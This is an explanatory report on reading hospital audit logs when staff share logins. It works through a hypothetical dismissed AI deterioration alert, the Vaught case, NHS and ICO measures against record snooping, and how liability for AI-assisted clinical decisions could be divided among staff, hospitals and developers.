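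Override rates also need to be separate for each type of alert. Suppose Ward A receives 90 routine reminders and 10 deterioration alerts, and overrides 80 of the reminders and none of the deterioration alerts. Ward B receives 10 reminders and 90 deterioration alerts, and overrides 45 of the deterioration alerts and none of the reminders. The combined rates are 80% for Ward A and 45% for Ward B, so a manager who saw only those would worry more about Ward A, even though Ward B overrode half of its deterioration alerts.

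**Batch approvals.** A doctor may spend 10 minutes reading a list of 50 routine repeat prescriptions and then approve them all with one click, so identical timestamps don't prove that the review was careless. To distinguish this from the practice at Cigna, the log needs to record when the doctor opened the list and how many items were on it. If the doctor approved all 50 after one minute, the average would be 1.2 seconds each, the same as at Cigna.

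On a ward with a large misattributed share, the hospital should calculate all of these measures for the ward as a whole.

### What an override meant in the Vaught case

A log entry can mislead even when it names the right person. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee, was prosecuted for the fatal error that one of Thompson and colleagues' interviewees mentioned. In December 2017 she went to get Versed, a sedative, for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient anxious about a scan. The medication cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam, so typing "VE" didn't find it. Vaught used the override, which gives access to drugs that a pharmacist has not yet approved for the patient, and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. She gave it to Murphey, who died.

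Prosecutors presented the override as evidence of recklessness. Vaught told the state nursing board that nurses at the hospital overrode the cabinets every day and couldn't get a bag of fluids without doing so. Kaiser Health News reported Vaught's explanation that a new record system was causing delays at the cabinets.

If Vaught was right about this, the override was very weak evidence of carelessness. Suppose careless nurses at such a hospital use the override for 90% of the drugs they take out and careful nurses for 80%. A careless nurse is then only 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125 times as likely as a careful one to override for a given drug, so an investigator who sees an override learns almost nothing about the nurse. At a hospital where careful nurses override 5% of the time and careless nurses still do so 90% of the time, a careless nurse would be 18 times as likely to override.

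The prosecution had stronger evidence outside the log. The cap on the vecuronium vial carried a warning that the drug causes paralysis, and vecuronium is a powder that a nurse must mix, while Versed is a liquid. In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and the judge sentenced her to three years' probation. An investigator testified that the hospital carried a "heavy burden of responsibility", but prosecutors charged only Vaught.

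The same reasoning applies to AI alerts. Before anyone draws conclusions from a single dismissal, they should find out how often staff on that ward dismissed the same kind of alert that month. If staff nearly always dismissed it, the hospital should ask why it kept the alert.

### Investigating the 02:10 alert

When the name in a log may be wrong, an investigator first has to establish who used the login. In 2025 the technology site 404 Media reported that a US Drug Enforcement Administration agent had searched a network of licence-plate cameras with the login of a police detective in Palos Heights, near Chicago. The reason entered for the search was "immigration violation". Illinois law bars the use of these cameras for immigration enforcement, so the detective appeared to have broken state law. The police department said that the agent had used the login without the detective's knowledge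 and that it had since changed the password.

The department that gave that explanation has an interest in clearing its detective. Still, a reason that doesn't fit the account holder's job is a good cue to ask who was using the account. The dismissal at 02:10 gives no such cue, because a doctor might well have dismissed that alert.

Suppose the invented ward had no badge check that night and staff found patient 3342 collapsed at 05:30. The log shows that dr.a overrode a deterioration alert three hours earlier. An investigation could go as follows.

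1. Copy the records before any system deletes them. These include the audit log, the AI system's own log, door and badge records, the computer's login history and the bedside monitor's readings. *Stopping unlawful access to records guidance for IG professionals* warns that more than one system or organisation may hold the audit information, so find out early who holds what. Tell the family what the hospital knows so far, without naming Dr A as the person who dismissed the alert.
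2. Write down only what the log supports, which is that someone used Dr A's session to dismiss the alert. The dismissal is a lead, and the report should keep this wording until there is better evidence.
3. Work out where people were. Compare the rota with door records and with other entries between about 01:30 and 02:45. Include students and agency staff who may not have accounts. In this case, a colleague's notes put Dr A at another patient's bedside at about 02:10, and nurse.c entered vital signs for patient 3342 from a different computer at 02:14.
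4. Interview Dr A and the nurse separately, and let each bring a colleague or union representative. Explain beforehand what the hospital may do with their answers. Begin with "What do you remember about patient 3342 that night?" and show the log entry only after they have given their own account, because seeing it may change what they remember.
5. Check the AI's part. Run the model again with the odd reading removed and see whether the score still passes the threshold. Ask the engineers whether the monitor recorded a poor signal from the sensor.
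6. Grade each finding separately, and give the evidence for the grade.

An investigator who has only the log should ask staff whether they opened a record before asking why, since a colleague may have used their session. In Bristol, at least five NHS staff may have opened the records of Oliver McGowan, a teenager who died in 2016, without a proper reason. *Investigation into NHS staff over access to teenager's records* (Dean, 2026) reports that the hospital trust also contacted former employees and asked them why they had accessed the records. The trust may have had other evidence that they did.

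The fifth step is possible only if the log has kept the AI system's inputs. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental system, Decision2Care, that diagnoses emergency patients by choosing from lists of options. At each step it logs the question, the patient data it had at the time, the probability of every option and the rule it applied. A reviewer can remove one result and run the case again.

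When Bao and colleagues removed the lipase and amylase blood tests, accuracy among patients with pancreatitis fell by 54 percentage points. In the four cases where the system was confident but wrong, they traced each decision to a single imaging report. They used past records from a Boston hospital, and nobody has yet used the method in a live investigation. The method explains why the software made a recommendation, but not why a person rejected it.

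On the invented ward, suppose the alert score falls from 0.81 to 0.35 when the odd reading is removed. The alert then depended on that reading, and dismissing the alert would have been reasonable if the sensor was loose. If the score fell only to 0.74, the other vital signs would have triggered the alert anyway, and the nurse's explanation would not be enough to justify dismissing it.

### How sure the investigator can be

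In the earlier worked example, Dr A made 14 of the 44 overrides logged under Dr A's name and colleagues made the other 30. With no other evidence, the chance that Dr A made any particular one of them is 32%. Professional disciplinary panels in the UK decide on the balance of probabilities, meaning that an allegation must be more likely than not to be true. The log entry alone would not meet that standard, and a criminal conviction requires much stronger proof.

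The colleague's notes change the odds. Suppose that notes like these exist on half the occasions when somebody else uses Dr A's session, and on one in 50 of the occasions when Dr A is really at the keyboard, because the colleague got the time wrong. The two explanations then compare like this:

Dr A: 14 × 0.02 = 0.28  
Someone else: 30 × 0.5 = 15

The chance that it was Dr A falls to 0.28 ÷ 15.28, or about 2%. Real investigators won't have such exact numbers, but they can still ask how often they would expect to see each piece of evidence if the other explanation were true. The calculation is strong evidence that it wasn't Dr A, but it doesn't show that it was the nurse, who is one of several people who could have used the computer.

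If the nurse remembers the alert and describes the loose probe, the report might contain these findings:

| Finding | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dr A did not dismiss the alert | Dr A's account and a colleague's notes | High |
| The nurse dismissed it | The nurse's account, and vital signs entered four minutes later | High |
| The sensor was loose | The nurse's account and a weak signal in the monitor's records | Moderate |
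| The dismissal delayed treatment | No alert appeared between 02:10 and 05:30 | Low, because nobody knows what a doctor would have done |

If the nurse denies it or doesn't remember, the second finding drops to "possible", and the report should leave the name out. People sometimes accept blame to protect a colleague, so an admission needs checking too. The nurse's mention of the probe supports the admission because that detail wasn't in the log.

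Knowing what happened to the patient makes it hard to judge fairly whether the dismissal was reasonable. The hospital could give several nurses from other wards the facts known at 02:10, without the outcome, and ask what they would have done. If most would have dismissed the alert, disciplining this nurse won't prevent similar cases.

Hospitals don't always treat the log so cautiously. CHFT's *A reminder to think twice before looking at healthcare records*, a notice from an NHS trust in the north of England, tells staff that it is "straightforward" for IT colleagues to see who has opened a record. The NHS England guidance gives investigation duties to information governance staff, line managers, HR, technical teams and lawyers, but it doesn't include a step for checking who was at the keyboard.

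### Whether to punish misuse of records

This gap became more important in 2026, when British hospitals and regulators began to threaten staff who open records without a work reason (snooping). *NHS Warns Staff Over Unauthorized Access to Patient Data* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in May a hospital trust sacked 11 staff and gave 14 written warnings because of access to the files of people killed or injured in Nottingham's knife attacks of 2023. In June, a hospital in Cambridgeshire began investigating about 40 staff over access to an injured child's records.

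NHS England then launched a campaign that urged staff not to let curiosity "kill your career". According to Viggers (2026) in *New NHS guidance on unlawfully accessing patient records*, NHS England's chief executive, Jim Mackey, wrote to all trust leaders. NHS Digital's *Stopping unlawful access to records* warns that unlawful access can lead to dismissal, referral to professional regulators and prosecution.

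The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), followed in November by announcing that it had written to more than 200 health leaders (*UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping*, 2026). It asked each to confirm personally that their organisation controls who can see records, looks for suspicious access, makes its expectations clear to staff and acts when something goes wrong. Leaders who haven't reviewed these arrangements in the past six months have three months to do so.

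There is a good case for being firm with staff who snoop. Patients who fear that staff will read their records out of curiosity may withhold something a doctor needs to know. Snooping also harms its victims, and organisations don't always take that harm seriously. Nicola Byrne, the National Data Guardian, who advises on confidentiality in England, describes a victim of a malicious breach whose complaint got a far weaker response than it deserved. In British Columbia, the OIPC's *Information and Privacy Commissioner confirms health authority updates following snooping incidents* (2026) followed 71 incidents by 36 workers after a disaster at a festival. The commissioner, Michael Harvey, had recommended discipline strong enough to deter others but also said there is "no cure-all".

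The threats may not deter much. In a 2013 review of research on crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. The ICO received more than 300 reports of unauthorised access from the health sector between January and mid-October 2026, or about 380 a year. It has prosecuted 16 healthcare staff in the past decade, fewer than two a year. Reports may have been rarer in earlier years, and employers can dismiss staff without a prosecution, but staff who see these figures are unlikely to fear prosecution.

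Detection is also patchy. In the National Data Guardian's *The difficult reality of inappropriate access to health and care records* (2026), Byrne writes that some organisations have software that flags suspicious access but lack the staff to check the flags. Many cases come to light only when a patient complains or a colleague notices something. Byrne calls the problem "systemic" and rejects the idea that only a few bad individuals are to blame. The National Data Guardian's full report, *Understanding inappropriate access to health and care records by staff* (2026), sets out nine themes and deliberately makes no recommendations. Its evidence comes from conversations and workshops with professionals, so it is more useful for understanding how cases arise than for estimating how many there are.

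The ICO and the Guardian disagree less than their tone suggests. The ICO's *Curiosity is not an excuse* (2026) describes inappropriate access as rare and "primarily a cultural challenge". For an audit log, the more important disagreement is about what happens to people who share logins to do their work.

Hospitals use the same log to investigate snooping and login sharing. Tougher penalties for snooping should make honest staff more careful about leaving a session open, because they could lose their jobs over a colleague's snooping. The same penalties also give a determined snooper more reason to use someone else's session. NHS England's suggested warning signs include opening the record of a relative, a neighbour, a colleague or a well-known person. If a nurse used Dr A's open session to read about a neighbour, software checking the log would compare the patient's address with Dr A's and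 probably find no match.

Punishing everyone who shares a login would make sharing harder to detect and deprive investigators of their best evidence. In the 02:10 investigation, the finding against the nurse depends largely on the nurse's own account. If the hospital dismisses the nurse for using Dr A's session, the next nurse who does the same will have reason to claim not to remember, and the doctor named in the log will then have more trouble proving the log wrong. The American Nurses Association made a similar argument about the Vaught case, warning that criminal charges for medical errors would discourage nurses from reporting them.

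Patient.info, a British health website, tries to combine the two approaches in its advice to GP practices. *How to prevent smartcard sharing and why it matters* suggests discussing the problem without judgement and checking that there are enough working card readers. It also suggests reminding staff that "actions logged under their name are their responsibility". This reminder may persuade people to lock their screens, but it would be a mistake as a rule for investigators, because it would make Dr A responsible for a decision Dr A knew nothing about. Patient.info's *How to spot and stop internal IG risks* gives better advice when it tells practices not to force staff into sharing access.

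A hospital could reasonably punish snooping and any use of another person's login to hide something, but treat sharing logins for patient care as a problem to fix. Staff who report such sharing, or admit it in an investigation, would face no discipline for the sharing itself. Because people can falsely claim a clinical reason afterwards, the investigator has to check whether the patient was theirs at the time. The protection shouldn't be permanent, because staff who still lend passwords have much less of an excuse once their ward has working badges, quick logins and accounts for newcomers.

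### Who should answer for an AI-assisted decision

Identifying the nurse doesn't settle how much blame the nurse should bear. The older view in medicine is that one named clinician answers for each decision. This gives the patient someone to question and the clinician a strong reason to check before clicking.

Making a whole team responsible can weaken this incentive. Suppose an alert goes to five people, and each independently has a 30% chance of acting on it. The chance that somebody acts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If each person assumes a colleague will deal with it and the individual chance falls to 5%, the chance that somebody acts is only 23%. Assigning the alert to one named nurse who responds 80% of the time would be much safer.

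The argument against relying on one person is that an individual controls little. The nurse at 02:10 didn't choose the alert's threshold or false alarm rate, the number of computers on the ward, or how soon a screen locks. If the nurse alone takes the blame, the people who did choose those things have no reason to change them.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, took up this argument on 29 October 2026 with a framework for liability when AI contributes to harm, calling for "clear accountability" to protect patients. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the framework gives separate responsibilities to physicians, AI developers and the organisations that deploy the tools. On this view, physicians shouldn't be the last barrier between AI and patients when so much of AI's development and use is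 outside their control.

According to Balonis (2026), in *Clinical AI's Liability Question Is Really an Access Question*, physicians answer for the clinical judgement that they can meaningfully exercise, and health care organisations for how they choose, install, govern and monitor AI systems. A physician's oversight can't make up for poor evidence or a badly designed system. Balonis works for a company that sells data security and has an interest in hospitals worrying about their records, but the point about who holds the evidence is fair, because only the hospital, of the three parties, controls who and what can access patient data.

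The AMA also has an interest, since a framework that moves blame towards hospitals and vendors suits its members. Its earlier principles for AI had already committed it to seeking limits on physicians' liability. Other doctors' bodies have seen the matter differently. Law360 quotes the AMA's Jesse Ehrenfeld, who wanted "shared liability", objecting that principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards would make the physician solely liable for harm. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard who doesn't speak for doctors, was also surprised by the federation's emphasis on physicians and thought that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI badly.

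The framework is a policy position and doesn't change the law. It also has a gap for the 02:10 case, since its three parties don't include nurses, and a nurse answered the alert. Its main idea still works there if each person or organisation answers for what they could control:

| Who | What they could control | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse | Whether to check the sensor and the patient again | The judgement that the reading was wrong |
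| Dr A | Whether to log out at 01:55 | Leaving the session open, which is a much smaller matter than the dismissal |
| The hospital | The screen lock, the computers, the staffing and the alert rules | A session that stayed open for 15 minutes on a shared computer |
| The developer | How often the alert is wrong and what it displays | Any failure to show that one odd reading had raised the score |

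The lack of alerts after 02:10 could belong in either of the last two rows. Whoever set the lockout to eight hours should answer for it, whether the developer fixed that length or the hospital chose it from a menu. The settings need their own record of who changed them and when, because an investigator can't divide responsibility without it.

Under this division, one named person remains responsible for responding to each alert, and the hospital is accountable for giving that person a fair chance to respond well. Someone senior needs to be accountable for the hospital's part, and the AMA's *Implement health AI first decide who's accountable* recommends establishing executive accountability within the hospital's governance of AI. A sensible test is whether that executive sees the ward's figures for unanswered alerts and unidentified responses, and can fund more computers.

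A hospital may end up paying for a fault in the alert even when the investigation finds that the developer caused it. This can happen if the contract has an indemnification clause in which the hospital promises to cover the developer's legal costs. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. The hospital's lawyers should look for such a clause before the hospital buys the system, when it can still ask the vendor to take it out.
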